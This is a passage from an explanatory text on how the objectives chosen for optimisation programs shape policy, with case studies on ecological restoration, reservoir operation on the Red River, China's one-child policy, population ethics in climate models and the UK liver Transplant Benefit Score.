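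A later study isolates the effect of the weights better. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) trained CAPTAIN to choose land for restoration. They fixed the weight on cost at 0.5 and divided the remaining 0.5 between storing carbon and reducing extinction risk. In simulations with 500 species, giving the full 0.5 to carbon reduced the extinction risk of 30 per cent of species. Moving 0.1 from carbon to extinction risk raised that share to more than 70 per cent.

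They then applied three of the policies to data on 3,789 species of trees and shrubs in South America's Atlantic Forest, restoring about 30 per cent of the region each time:

| Weight on carbon | Weight on extinction risk | Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | Species found only outside restored areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 69 to 70 | 42 to 55 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 54 to 59 | 3 to 16 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 30 to 37 | 2 to 8 |

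Equal weights lose about a fifth of the carbon and bring most of the neglected species into restored areas. Ignoring carbon altogether loses much more of it and adds only a few more species. Many people would choose the middle row for that reason, although someone who thinks no species should be lost for the sake of carbon might not.

The exact figures are less certain than the pattern because Silvestro and colleagues had to use random draws to fill in missing data, such as each species' sensitivity to disturbance. The score for extinction risk also weights species by how threatened they are, so restoring land for a given share of a critically endangered species' population counts 64 times as much as doing the same for a species in the safest category.

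### Who pays for a protected area

The "cost" in these models may not reflect what local people lose. For the Atlantic Forest, Silvestro and colleagues estimated it from travel time to towns, elevation and the market value of crops. A field that feeds a poor family may produce little of market value, so a program that minimises this cost will tend to treat the field as low-cost.

In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of conservation are spread across the world, while the losses are concentrated among people who can no longer hunt, farm or mine in the protected area. Governments created some early reserves by forcing communities off their land. *Now is the time for conservationists to stand up for social justice* argues that conservationists still mostly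 involve local residents after choosing the site.

As a remedy, Silvestro and colleagues propose showing draft plans to local groups, learning a separate reward from each group's responses, and running the program again. They consider combining the rewards in a weighted average, but worry that the result might satisfy nobody or sacrifice a minority's livelihood. They choose to apply maximin to the groups' satisfaction instead.

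Maximin would protect a small hunting community from being outvoted by a city, but someone still has to decide who counts as a group. If a mining company counts as a group and strongly opposes every plan that limits mining, maximin may give it more influence than any other group. A group could also gain influence by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. The method is still a proposal, with no results from real communities.

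### Four ways to protect Hanoi

Sometimes people agree on what to protect and the formula fails to protect it. The four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin generate electricity, supply farms and shield Hanoi from floods. Full reservoirs produce more power, but they have no room to hold back a flood. In *Rival framings* (2017), Quinn, Reed and colleagues optimised the operation of these reservoirs under four formulations:

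1. The "worst case" formulation ran each plan through 50 simulated periods of 20 years. It averaged the results within each period and judged the plan by the worst of the 50 averages.
2. The "worst first percentile" formulation used 1,000 simulated single years and judged each plan by how it did in a one-in-a-hundred bad year.
3. The "expected value" formulation used average years for power and water supply, but kept the one-in-a-hundred standard for the highest flood level.
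4. The last formulation added a goal to the third, which was to keep power production steady from year to year.

The worst-case formulation measured floods with a damage score that rose very steeply once the water at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres. The other three formulations used the highest water level of the year and required a one-in-a-hundred flood to stay below 13.4 metres, the top of the dikes.

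Each formulation produced a set of plans with different compromises. Quinn and colleagues then tested every plan on a much larger set of simulated river flows and scored it by the measures of all four formulations.

Several plans from the worst-case formulation would let a one-in-a-hundred flood over the dikes, although this formulation was meant to be the most cautious. Vietnam's agriculture ministry had wanted conservative plans, and the national flood committee had suggested the damage score. The plans did well on electricity by every measure, but they tended to keep the large Hoa Binh reservoir full for power and rely on a much smaller one to catch floods. The main fault was that the formulation averaged damage across years. A single flood with a damage score of 20, followed by 19 dry years, has the same average as damage of 1 every year, so dry years could offset a catastrophe even with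 the steep penalty.

Nobody had decided that electricity mattered more than protecting Hanoi from floods, but officials who saw only the worst-case scores could have picked a compromise that looked sensible without learning that it left the city exposed. The second formulation found plans that kept a one-in-a-hundred flood below the dikes, though they produced less power. Its safest plans also kept the river moderately high for longer, which puts steady pressure on the dikes, so officials would still have to choose between kinds of flood risk.

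The formulations differed in their objectives and also in the number and length of the simulated periods, so the study does not isolate the effect of one term as Lang's climate runs did. It does give a practical test for any optimiser, which is to score its plans by measures it was not optimising, since the residents of Hanoi would care about the height of the water whichever formula the engineers had used.

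### Who defines the problem

Engineers have power over a policy when they choose its formula. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, analyse this power by looking at what people must define before a program can learn a policy:

- The states are the facts about the world that the program can take into account.
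- The actions are the things it can do.
- The rewards are the scores it receives for the results.

In the fishery example, the state is the number of fish, the action is a yearly quota and the reward is the catch. If the state also included the seals that eat the fish, the program could learn a different quota. If the action were instead to close certain waters at certain times, the program could not recommend a quota, and different boats might lose out.

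Chapman and colleagues connect these choices to three kinds of power. Whoever sets the reward can favour one group's interests over another's. Whoever decides which rewards and environments are possible controls the agenda. Whoever defines the states and actions can shape what other people take for granted, so that they accept the result without noticing the alternatives. Even when elected officials make the final decision, they may be choosing only among options that a software company has defined.

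Chapman and colleagues concede that this problem is not specific to reinforcement learning, because people with power over environmental decisions already defined the problems. Clark's 1973 model, for example, had a state (the number of animals), an action (the catch) and a reward (discounted revenue), and anyone can work through it with a pencil. They think the difference now is that developers gain some of this power and that learned policies are harder to question.

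The second point is strongest for large neural networks. CAPTAIN's restoration policy uses a small one, with 16 inputs for each piece of land and two hidden layers of three and two nodes, and its developers published the reward formula. An outsider can therefore dispute the 64-to-1 weighting of endangered species without understanding the network. Outsiders couldn't do this if a company kept its reward secret, which is a good reason for the open-source requirement that Chapman and colleagues recommend.

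### Does nature count only through people?

Clark's whales count only for what they fetch when dead. One objection is that this leaves out other benefits to people. A modeller can answer it by adding a yearly benefit v for each living whale, as a share of its price, to cover things such as tourism. With free harvesting, the best population becomes

> (K / 2) × (1 − (d − v) / r)

up to a maximum of K. For the slow-breeding species at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a v of 2 per cent raises the best population from 0 to 200. A v of 5 per cent raises it to 500, and at 10 per cent the owner should not hunt at all. This is fairly easy to defend to the people who pay for conservation, since they get something in return. But if tourists lose interest in whales, v falls to zero and the program recommends extinction again.

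Someone who thinks a species matters for its own sake will want protection that does not depend on tourists. A constraint that at least 200 whales survive would provide it, and in this case would reduce the profit by only 4 per cent. The owner could sell 800 whales now and 8 a year afterwards, which together are worth as much as 960 sold today, compared with 1,000 without the constraint.

Another way is to give every surviving species a value in the objective, as CAPTAIN's reward for preventing extinctions does. Planners may use the same formula for different reasons. One may think that any species might turn out to be useful, and another that extinction is bad in itself. Only the second would have a clear reason to include a beetle that nobody will ever see or use.

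A third view is that individual animals matter. The constraint of 200 survivors permits killing 800 whales, each of which may suffer and lose years of life. A utilitarian who counts animal welfare would subtract that harm from the objective for every whale caught, and if the harm exceeded the price, the best catch would be zero. Someone who thinks whales have rights would constrain the catch to zero, whatever the price.

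Conrad and Bjorndal (1991), in *Economics And The Resumption Of Commercial Whaling*, discuss a utilitarian position and one that extends human rights to animals. They recommend letting each country decide democratically whether to allow whaling, provided that no stock is threatened with extinction. In a model, this would be a minimum population, with voters deciding whether to allow whaling above it. This is a workable compromise between people who disagree, but it protects the species without protecting individual whales. A defender of whales' rights would object that a human vote cannot make killing them permissible.

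Concern for species and concern for individuals can also lead to opposite decisions. Chapman and colleagues describe an underwater robot on the Great Barrier Reef that carries 200 lethal injections for crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat the coral. The injections serve an objective that counts coral species, but they would serve one that counts individual welfare only if the starfish feel little or nothing, or if saving the reef prevents more suffering than the injections cause.

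In *Beyond Human Values*, Morris and Peng raise the same issue about general-purpose AI systems that may come to influence land use. They argue that the main methods for making such systems behave well focus entirely on human preferences and harms to humans, and leave out animals and ecosystems. Because human preferences can include concern for animals, these methods could still protect an animal, but only to the extent that people happened to care about it, as with the whales that depend on tourists.

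People have to write the objective because whales cannot, but that doesn't limit it to benefits for people. Similarly, parents choosing a treatment for their baby decide how much the baby's own pain should count.

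## A case history: computing an optimal population for China

Colin Clark's model calculated how many whales an owner should keep to make the most profit. In the same decade, European engineers applied related mathematics to the size of a country's population. A Chinese missile scientist learned of their work, and China's leaders used his group's results to justify limiting most couples to one child.

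### Steering a population by its births

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering something that changes over time, such as a rocket, towards a goal using the least time or resources. In *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, Olsder and Strijbos of Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands applied it to an overpopulated country. They wanted to find the quickest way to reach a smaller population with a chosen number of people at each age.

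Their model follows p(t, r), the number of people of age r at time t:

> ∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r) × p

The left side is the rate at which a group's size changes as its members age together. The right side is the group's losses, where μ(r) is the death rate at age r. The number of 30-year-olds in any year is therefore the number of births 30 years earlier, multiplied by the share who survive to 30. The planner controls only the number of births.

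Reaching the target takes at least one full lifetime, because everyone born before the change has to die first. The simplest plan is to cut births to their final level at once. But that would leave few workers supporting many old people, so Olsder and Strijbos added a constraint that people of working age must always make up at least a fixed share of the population.

They illustrate this with an example they admit is not very realistic. If we set the human lifespan at 80 years, nobody dies earlier, everyone under 40 works, and workers must make up at least a third of the population. The aim is to shrink the population to an eighth of its size. Cutting births to an eighth at once would do this in 80 years, but after 40 years there would be eight older people for every worker. The fastest permitted plan halves births immediately, again after 40 years and once more after 80, and takes 160 years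 in total.

Like the reservoir problem, this one is linear. It also has ties, because other plans take 160 years too, including some with sudden bursts of births. Olsder and Strijbos get a single answer by also requiring that births never rise.

The target of an eighth is an input, and the mathematics gives the fastest route to whatever final population the planner enters. Olsder and Strijbos note that it works equally well for making a population grow. It provides no reason to prefer one size to another. Within the constraints, it optimizes only for speed, although a slower plan might be much easier on the people living through it.

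The formulation leaves out migration, which would be easy to add. It also leaves out how a government would get couples to have the planned number of children, and Olsder and Strijbos state that their paper is not about the social and political problems of doing so. As a result, a fall in births gets the same score whether couples want smaller families or officials force women to have abortions. The only constraint protecting people who want children is that births cannot go below zero. In their conclusion, Olsder and Strijbos mention a minimum level of fertility as a constraint they had not considered.

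### From Twente to Beijing

Song Jian, a missile scientist who had trained in the Soviet Union, visited Twente with a Chinese delegation in the spring of 1975. According to Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, Olsder ran out of things to talk about and took Song for a beer. Olsder described his group's work on population, which immediately interested Song. The two met again at a conference in Helsinki in 1978, but Olsder didn't learn that Song had used the model until a journalist told him in 2008.

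The UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) explains why scientists at a missile laboratory came to study births. Mao Zedong's rule had largely destroyed sociology and demography in China, while most defence scientists had been able to keep working. They also had powerful computers and good political connections.

Susan Greenhalgh, the anthropologist who has studied what happened next in most detail, argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the limits of the world's resources, between 1978 and 1980. He used it to redefine China's population problem, proposed one child for all couples, and persuaded the country's leaders that this was the only solution. The description of her book *Just One Child* (UC Press, 2008) refers to a strategy that "treated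 people like missiles".

Part of the case for the policy was a frightening projection. An opinion article by a critic of the policy in the Taipei Times (2023) reports that Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan predicted more than 4.2 billion Chinese people by 2080, though accounts differ on the figure. The population would have had to grow from about 1 billion in 1980 by about 1.4 per cent a year for a century. It had grown by 1.57 per cent in 1975, but growth was falling, and the government was already aiming for 1 per cent in the countryside and 0.6 per cent in the cities by 1980.

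Song's group also calculated that the best population for China in about 2080 was 700 million or less, according to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015). To reach this target, women would have to average closer to one child than two.

A target like this depends on estimates of future food, water and production, and on how well people ought to live. If China could supply 420 million tonnes of grain in 2080, that would support 700 million people at 600 kilograms each, much of it as animal feed, or 1.4 billion at 300 kilograms each. Agronomists can study how much grain the land will yield, but that won't settle whether it is better to have 700 million people who eat a lot of meat or twice as many who eat little. Calling one of these populations "optimal" hides that choice, as it did with the water.

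The results reached the leaders quickly. The bibliography in Kocsis (2010), *Susan Greenhalgh*, a Hungarian translation of one of Greenhalgh's articles, lists a report by Song and two colleagues dated 31 January 1980. On 7 March, Song, Tian and the same two colleagues published an article on the country's population goals in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Tian, who had publicly argued for the target, recalls that the Party's Secretariat ordered meetings on population that year and that he drafted the report summing up the discussion for the leadership.

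Salvo's *China Bound* dates the Party's announcement of the one-child limit to 25 September 1980. Some accounts, including Waning's, date the policy from 1979, when leaders were already pushing for smaller families. Greenhalgh (2009), in *The Chinese biopolitical*, writes that the government relied on the defence scientists' research when it declared that "the only solution" was to limit all couples to one child, whatever the harm to society.

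### How much the calculation explains

It would be easy to conclude from this that an equation caused the one-child policy. The history before 1980 makes that hard to believe.

Whyte and colleagues show that China began compulsory birth planning in the early 1970s, while Mao was still alive. Under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", officials made couples marry late, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Local workers recorded women's menstrual cycles to detect forbidden pregnancies. Officials threatened to deny registration to extra children, which would leave them without access to rations and schooling.

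Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. By 2015 it was perhaps 1.4 or 1.5, so at least 70 per cent of the fall came before the one-child policy. Fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s, even though the campaign became far more brutal. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations.

Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues also had their own reasons for a stricter limit, since they wanted income per person to rise as fast as possible. Whyte and colleagues find that the leaders were already considering a one-child policy in 1978, before Song's group published its projections. Whyte's *Modifying China's One-Child Policy* describes the projections as the rationale that the leaders "were looking for".

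Other experts were proposing similar policies. In 1980 three Chinese demographers published *Five recommendations for controlling population growth in China*, which included prohibiting third children and advocating one child per couple. These measures were milder than a one-child limit for everyone, but similar enough to suggest that the idea did not depend on control theory.

Song's target may have mattered most because it ruled out a compromise. Whyte and colleagues cite research showing that China could have approached or reached replacement level, the fertility at which each generation just replaces the last, by limiting couples to two well-spaced children. That would have been enough to stop growth eventually, but not to bring the population down to 700 million by 2080. Leaders who accepted the target as a scientific finding therefore had much less reason to consider a two-child policy.

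Olsder thinks the policy would have come without him, perhaps at another time or in a slightly different form. That is plausible, although he has an obvious reason to hope so. He calls his research purely mathematical and says the policy can be defended at the national level "if you want to shrink a population". His method takes that goal as given. He also suspects he might not have shared the work if he had known what would follow, so he does not seem to think that being purely mathematical made it harmless.

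Nobody can know whether the leaders would have settled for two children in 1980 without Song, and Whyte and colleagues note that the record of how they decided is still unclear. The case shows that a government can mistake a chosen target for a finding in a decision affecting hundreds of millions of people, but not how often this happens. The documents reveal some of the conditions that made the mistake easier. The rival experts had lost their institutions, the leaders wanted a strict policy, and the people who calculated the target also helped to brief the leaders.

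### The 400 million births

Defenders of the policy often claim that it prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this number to a study for China's birth planning commission in the late 1990s. The study drew a straight line through the birth rate between 1950 and 1970, extended it to 1998 and counted 338 million fewer actual births than the line projected. Officials later moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980 and raised the total to 400 million.

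The extended line gives 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. Whyte and colleagues compared this with 16 countries that had similar birth rates to China's in 1970 and no compulsory programme. By 1998 their average had fallen to about 22. China's economy also grew faster than theirs, which would probably have lowered its birth rate further. The 400 million attributed to the one-child policy also includes effects of the earlier campaign, because fewer girls born in the 1970s meant fewer mothers twenty years later.

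The comparison is much better than a straight line, but it is not an experiment, and South Korea or Brazil may be a poor guide to what would have happened in China. Demographers still disagree about the number. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2018) published a critical reply to a later attempt to estimate it.

Even with a perfect count, we would not know whether preventing those births was good. Scientific American's *China's Population Could Shrink to Half by 2100* reports a United Nations projection that China will have 770 million people in 2100. That is not far above the number Song's group called optimal, yet many people now call it a crisis because there may be too few young people to support the old. The constraint on the working population in Olsder and Strijbos's model was meant to prevent this kind of problem. But whether 770 million is too many or too few also depends on what a population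 is supposed to be good for.

### Which population is best?

Greaves's *Optimum population size* describes finding the best population size as a constrained optimisation. The facts determine which populations are possible, and an ethical theory supplies the objective that ranks them. Chinese writers have also recognised the need for a goal. Yuan Xin's *可持续适度人口的理论构想* (1999) defines the optimum population as the best size for achieving a particular goal or set of goals.

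Suppose that China could have either 700 million people with a welfare of 10 each or 1.4 billion with a welfare of 6 each. Zero on this scale is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Three common views rank the two populations as follows:

| View | 700 million at 10 | 1.4 billion at 6 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: add up everyone's welfare | 7.0 billion | 8.4 billion | Larger |
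| Average: divide the total by the number of people | 10 | 6 | Smaller |
| Critical level of 3: add up the welfare each person has above 3 | 4.9 billion | 4.2 billion | Smaller |

The critical-level view is a family of objectives, one for each critical level, and somebody has to choose which to use. At a level of 2, both populations score 5.6 billion. Below 2, the larger population scores higher, and at 0 the view is the same as the total view.

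Under the total view, subtracting 2 from everyone's welfare can change how populations rank if their sizes differ, a difficulty that the reservoir problem did not have. It changes no ranking if the number of people is fixed. Someone who thinks that a life at 2 on this scale is no better than no life at all would rescore the two populations at 8 and 4, and their totals would be equal. To use the total view, a planner therefore has to know how good a life must be to be worth living, which census data do not include.

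Each view also has results that most people find hard to accept. On the total view, 8 billion people with a welfare of 1 are better than 700 million with a welfare of 10, because total welfare is 8 billion in the first case and 7 billion in the second. More generally, the total view implies that an enormous number of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

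The average view avoids this, but if everyone alive is in agony at −10, it implies that adding people at −5 is an improvement, because it raises the average. A critical level of 3 makes it bad to add somebody with a welfare of 2, even though her life is worth living and she harms nobody. It also makes adding ten such people worse than adding one person who suffers at −5, because the ten lower total value by 10 and the one lowers it by 8.

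The aim of China's leaders was closest to the average view, though they did not announce an ethical theory. Greenhalgh writes that population policy was meant to raise gross domestic product per head by slowing population growth. Output per head is a crude proxy for average welfare. A newborn lowers it at once and produces nothing for many years, no matter how happy the child is or how much the parents wanted it.

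All three views in the table compare only the final populations, so, like the Twente model, they leave out what people go through on the way. A planner could subtract any harm done during that transition. With a critical level of 3, the smaller population leads by 0.7 billion units, so it would lose its lead if the campaign reduced the welfare of the billion people alive in 1980 by more than 0.7 units each on average. A constraint against forced sterilisation would rule out such a campaign whatever the totals.

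### Total and average welfare in a climate model

The choice between the total and average views also affects policies unrelated to limiting births. The climate models discussed earlier multiply the average person's utility by the number of people, which is the total view with discounting. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, ran a version of DICE with this objective and then with one that adds up each period's discounted average utility, regardless of population size.

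They compared a high and a low United Nations projection of population growth. On the total view, the best carbon price for 2025 was 85 per cent higher with the high projection than with the low one, but on the average view it was only 5 per cent higher.

A larger population can raise the carbon price for two reasons. It emits more, which matters on either view but builds up slowly. It also means that more people will suffer from a warmer climate, which matters only if the objective counts them. Under the total view, population growth of 1 per cent a year adds about 1 per cent a year to the weight on the future, so it cancels about one percentage point of discounting. Scovronick and colleagues found that switching from the low population projection to the high one had about as much effect as lowering pure time preference from 1.5 per cent, the rate Nordhaus used, to 0.1 per cent, the rate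 Stern used.

The two objectives also disagree about whether a smaller population would be a good thing. With the carbon price at its best level in each case, Scovronick and colleagues scored each projection as a percentage of the value of the UN's medium projection:

| Objective | High projection | Medium projection | Low projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 99.5% | 100% | 100.6% |
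| Total welfare | 192.3% | 100% | 40.4% |

On the average view, population size hardly matters, because in this model it has little effect on how well each person lives. On the total view, the low projection loses more than half the value of the future. The exact percentages on this view depend on what level of consumption the model treats as zero welfare, for the same reason as in the Chinese example.

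Scovronick and colleagues calculated what it would cost to limit warming to 2 or 3 degrees. On the total view, moving from the medium population projection to the low one would soon save tens of billions of dollars a year, more than enough to pay for some voluntary education and family planning programmes that might bring about the change. On the average view, there would be almost no savings in the near term. The total view still counts having fewer people as a greater loss than the average view does. These results are consistent because the savings are only a small part of what the total view counts.

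DICE does not include people's ages or most of the other ways smaller families might improve lives, such as better health for mothers. Including those benefits could change the ranking on the total view. Without them, slower population growth ranks worse under the objective of a standard climate model, so an adviser who uses such a model to set a carbon price contradicts that objective by recommending slower growth to protect the climate.

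## Records of systems in use: livers, care programmes and school timetables

A liver score affects people much more directly than China's population target or the carbon prices of climate models, which reached people only through laws and budgets, alongside many other causes. A program ranks the patients, a hospital telephones one of them, and anyone with access to the records can see who got a transplant and who died waiting. Good records of this kind exist for Britain's liver scheme and for a program that selected American patients for extra care. Boston's plan for new school hours is different, because the city computed a timetable, announced it, and withdrew it before any pupil had followed it.

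### How the liver score works

For each liver from a brain-dead donor, the program makes two predictions about every adult who could receive it. One is how many days of the next five years the patient would live with this liver. The other is how many she would live without a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference:

> score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

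Five years is 1,826 days, so no score can be higher than that. A patient who can expect 1,600 days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300.

The allocation policy of NHS Blood and Transplant lists 16 inputs about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient inputs include age, disease, several blood tests and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of their tumours. The program calculates the score to five decimal places, so a predicted advantage of about one second of life can determine who gets the offer. If two patients still tie, the one with the lower registration number comes first.

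Other parts of the policy are unrelated to benefit. Only patients whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's are eligible. The program also starts by choosing at random between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the main list, which ranks people with chronic liver disease or the most common liver cancer by their score. Otherwise it uses a list of people with less usual reasons for needing a transplant, such as unbearable itching, ranked by how long they have waited. Waiting time does not affect a patient's rank on the main list. The British Liver Trust explains that, according to research, counting it would not help to save the sickest, to get the most life from each liver, or to find the patient who gains most. Those three goals do not include fairness to those who have waited longest, so a patient who thinks of the list as a queue may find this unfair.

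The statisticians tested those goals by simulation before the scheme began. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the work in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The statisticians used registry records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then took a separate group of past patients and simulated who would have received each liver if the program had ranked people by the first model, by the second, or by the difference between the two. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life under each rule, and chose to rank by the difference. Like Lang's climate runs, the simulation kept the facts fixed and changed the rule. But someone also had to choose the two measures, and a different rule might have done best if they had included how patients felt while they waited.

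The patient with the highest score is offered the liver, but their doctors can refuse it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) records 9,915 offers to named patients since 2018. Transplant centres declined 54 per cent of these offers and accepted another 20 per cent but did not use the liver for the named patient. The remaining 26 per cent led to a transplant. One patient had 34 offers. Who received a liver therefore depended on thousands of decisions by surgeons as well as on the formula.

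### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 Attia and colleagues published a study of how the score treats age. They took the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, and kept the 1,808 who had complete data and were ill enough to join the waiting list. They combined these records with representative synthetic data and modelled the score each person would get. The medians for two age groups were:

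| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is a British measure of the severity of liver disease, and patients usually need a score of at least 49 to join the transplant list. The two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the American and continental European measures, yet the older group's median allocation score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could reach an allocation score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means highly urgent disease.

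Almost all of the gap comes from the predictions about life without a transplant. The predictions about life afterwards differ by only 26 days, with the older group slightly ahead. They are this close because the program counts only the first five years after a transplant, which most people in both groups survive. If it counted whole lives, the younger group would probably be ahead, since a 30-year-old can usually expect to live longer with a new liver than a 65-year-old can.

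Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant gives the younger patient 27 more years and the older one 11. The gain that a score would count depends on where it stops:

| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 9 years |
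| 14 | 11 years | 11 years |
| 30 | 27 years | 11 years |

With a five-year limit, the older patient gets the liver by a wide margin. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change that. The younger patient gets it only if the score counts more than 14 years, because a shorter limit leaves out most of the years that she alone would live.

According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, the designers chose a five-year limit because they had no longer-term data when they set up the scheme. That is a respectable reason for not predicting the twentieth year, but it also means that the scheme gives no weight to a patient's sixth year after a transplant, and nobody seems to have defended that. A longer limit would have its own drawback, since a forecast of survival in 2046 has to rely on data from patients who had their operations decades ago, with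 older drugs and techniques.

Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions of 263 and 861 days inaccurate. Age makes many illnesses more dangerous, so an older patient may well die sooner than a younger one with the same blood tests, but the data could exaggerate the difference. Patients leave the list when they get a liver, so nobody finds out how long they would have lived without it. If doctors in the past tended to give livers quickly to the sickest young patients, the young patients who stayed on the list would make youth look safer than it is.

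If the predictions are right, there is a good argument for putting the older patient first. She has about nine months to live and the younger man has more than two years, so he may survive to receive another liver, whereas she will not. Ranking by need follows the same logic. But new older patients keep joining the list, so a younger man can be passed over many times and reach the front only when he is dangerously ill.

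### What happened on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, that people lived longer after joining it, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. Attia and colleagues add that death rates became equal across age groups, as livers that would previously have gone to younger patients went to older ones. Someone who thinks patients of every age should face the same risk of dying on the list could count that as a gain in fairness.

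The later figures from NHS Blood and Transplant are less encouraging. They follow adults for a year after they joined the list for a non-emergency transplant:

| Joined the list in | Had a transplant | Died or became too ill | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| 2018/19 (scheme's first year) | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
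| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

The rest left the list for other reasons. No later year has matched the first year's 6 per cent, although the latest figure is still better than those from before the scheme. The advantage has almost gone when outcomes are measured over two years. Of the people who joined in 2022/23, 12 per cent had died or become too ill within two years, compared with 12 to 14 per cent before 2018.

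Neither the early improvement nor the later decline can be attributed entirely to the formula. The scheme changed both where livers were offered and how patients were chosen. Before 2018, livers went to the nearest centres, which mostly chose patients by need. Afterwards, they went to named patients anywhere in the country, chosen by benefit. A national list ranked by need might also have saved lives. The scheme was then suspended for over three months in 2020 because of the pandemic. Livers covered by the scheme also became scarcer, with centres receiving offers from about 1,000 such donors in its first year and about 670 in 2024/25.

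Meanwhile, surgeons have used more livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, and local centres allocate these livers without the score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Activity* records 313 of these transplants in 2024/25, the most ever, against 561 from brain-dead donors. Local doctors can use the livers they control to help patients whom the score ranks low, so the score may affect younger people less than the modelled scores suggest.

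Some patients never reach either system. The British Liver Trust's *New research highlights stark inequalities in access to life-saving liver transplants* (2026) summarises a study of more than 82,000 people in England with chronic liver disease. The study found that 0.64 per cent had a transplant within a year of their first emergency admission and nearly 38 per cent died. People in the most deprived areas were about half as likely to get a transplant. An inspector could check every score since 2018 without noticing this, because the program ranks only people doctors have already put on the list.

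### Mistakes, disputes and the review of 2025

Some of the scheme's problems were mistakes. In September 2019, while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, NHS Blood and Transplant accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver program that altered how many patients appeared in the rankings. Staff removed it about a week later. In October 2022 the statisticians re-estimated the formulas behind the score, and in May 2023 they stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital.

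The patient groups also mention an adjustment meant to correct an unintended effect on people with liver cancer, and in April 2025 they asked whether it had worked. In the monitoring figures, named offers to these patients rose from 67 in 2021/22 to 111 in the year after the October 2022 update, then fell to 59 in the year to September 2025. Nobody can tell from these counts whether the adjustment worked without knowing how many offers the patients should have had.

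Other complaints would remain even if every prediction were perfect. The groups, whose statement attracted 103 signatures in a week, asked for peer review of the calculation and a clear explanation of how much each factor counts. They also wanted a review of the weight on age, more emphasis on the years after the fifth, and consideration of quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to work or do anything except nap on the sofa. "I wasn't living; I was existing," the patient wrote. The score counts each day in this state as a full day of life. A patient likely to survive this way for years therefore gets a low score, since she seems to have less to gain from a transplant.

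This affects some diseases more than others. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. These patients tend to be young, often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, and they can suffer badly for a long time without being close to death.

NHS Blood and Transplant had set up a formal review of the scheme, and a draft of its recommendations reached patient groups in September 2025. As PSC Support's *NLOS* describes it, the draft proposed:

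- a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and other clinical factors added to UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted factor
- an immediate appeals process for patients who dispute their priority
- a tool with which people could calculate scores themselves

The first proposal would reverse the designers' 2014 decision to choose benefit over need. Even if the simulations that favoured benefit were entirely correct, the reviewers could reasonably disagree with that decision by giving more weight to things the simulations did not count. Doctors can also measure need more reliably than benefit. The British Liver Trust notes that clinicians can predict who is likely to die without a transplant, whereas benefit is the hardest of the three goals to check.

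If older people die sooner than younger people with the same UKELD score, more of them will die on the waiting list under the proposal to ignore age. With better data, researchers could estimate how many. Whether to accept those deaths for the sake of younger patients' later decades depends on what the scheme is for. A 30-year-old may say that he has barely started his life, while a 65-year-old may say that her next year matters as much to her as his does to him, and that she has paid for the health service for forty years.

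The reviewers had finished by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the study on age, and Lisa Mumford would lead the review's implementation. A month earlier, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have. Patients have some reason to worry about delay. According to PSC Support, the review found that NHS Blood and Transplant had agreed on some changes more than five years earlier and had still not made them.

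### Health costs in place of health needs

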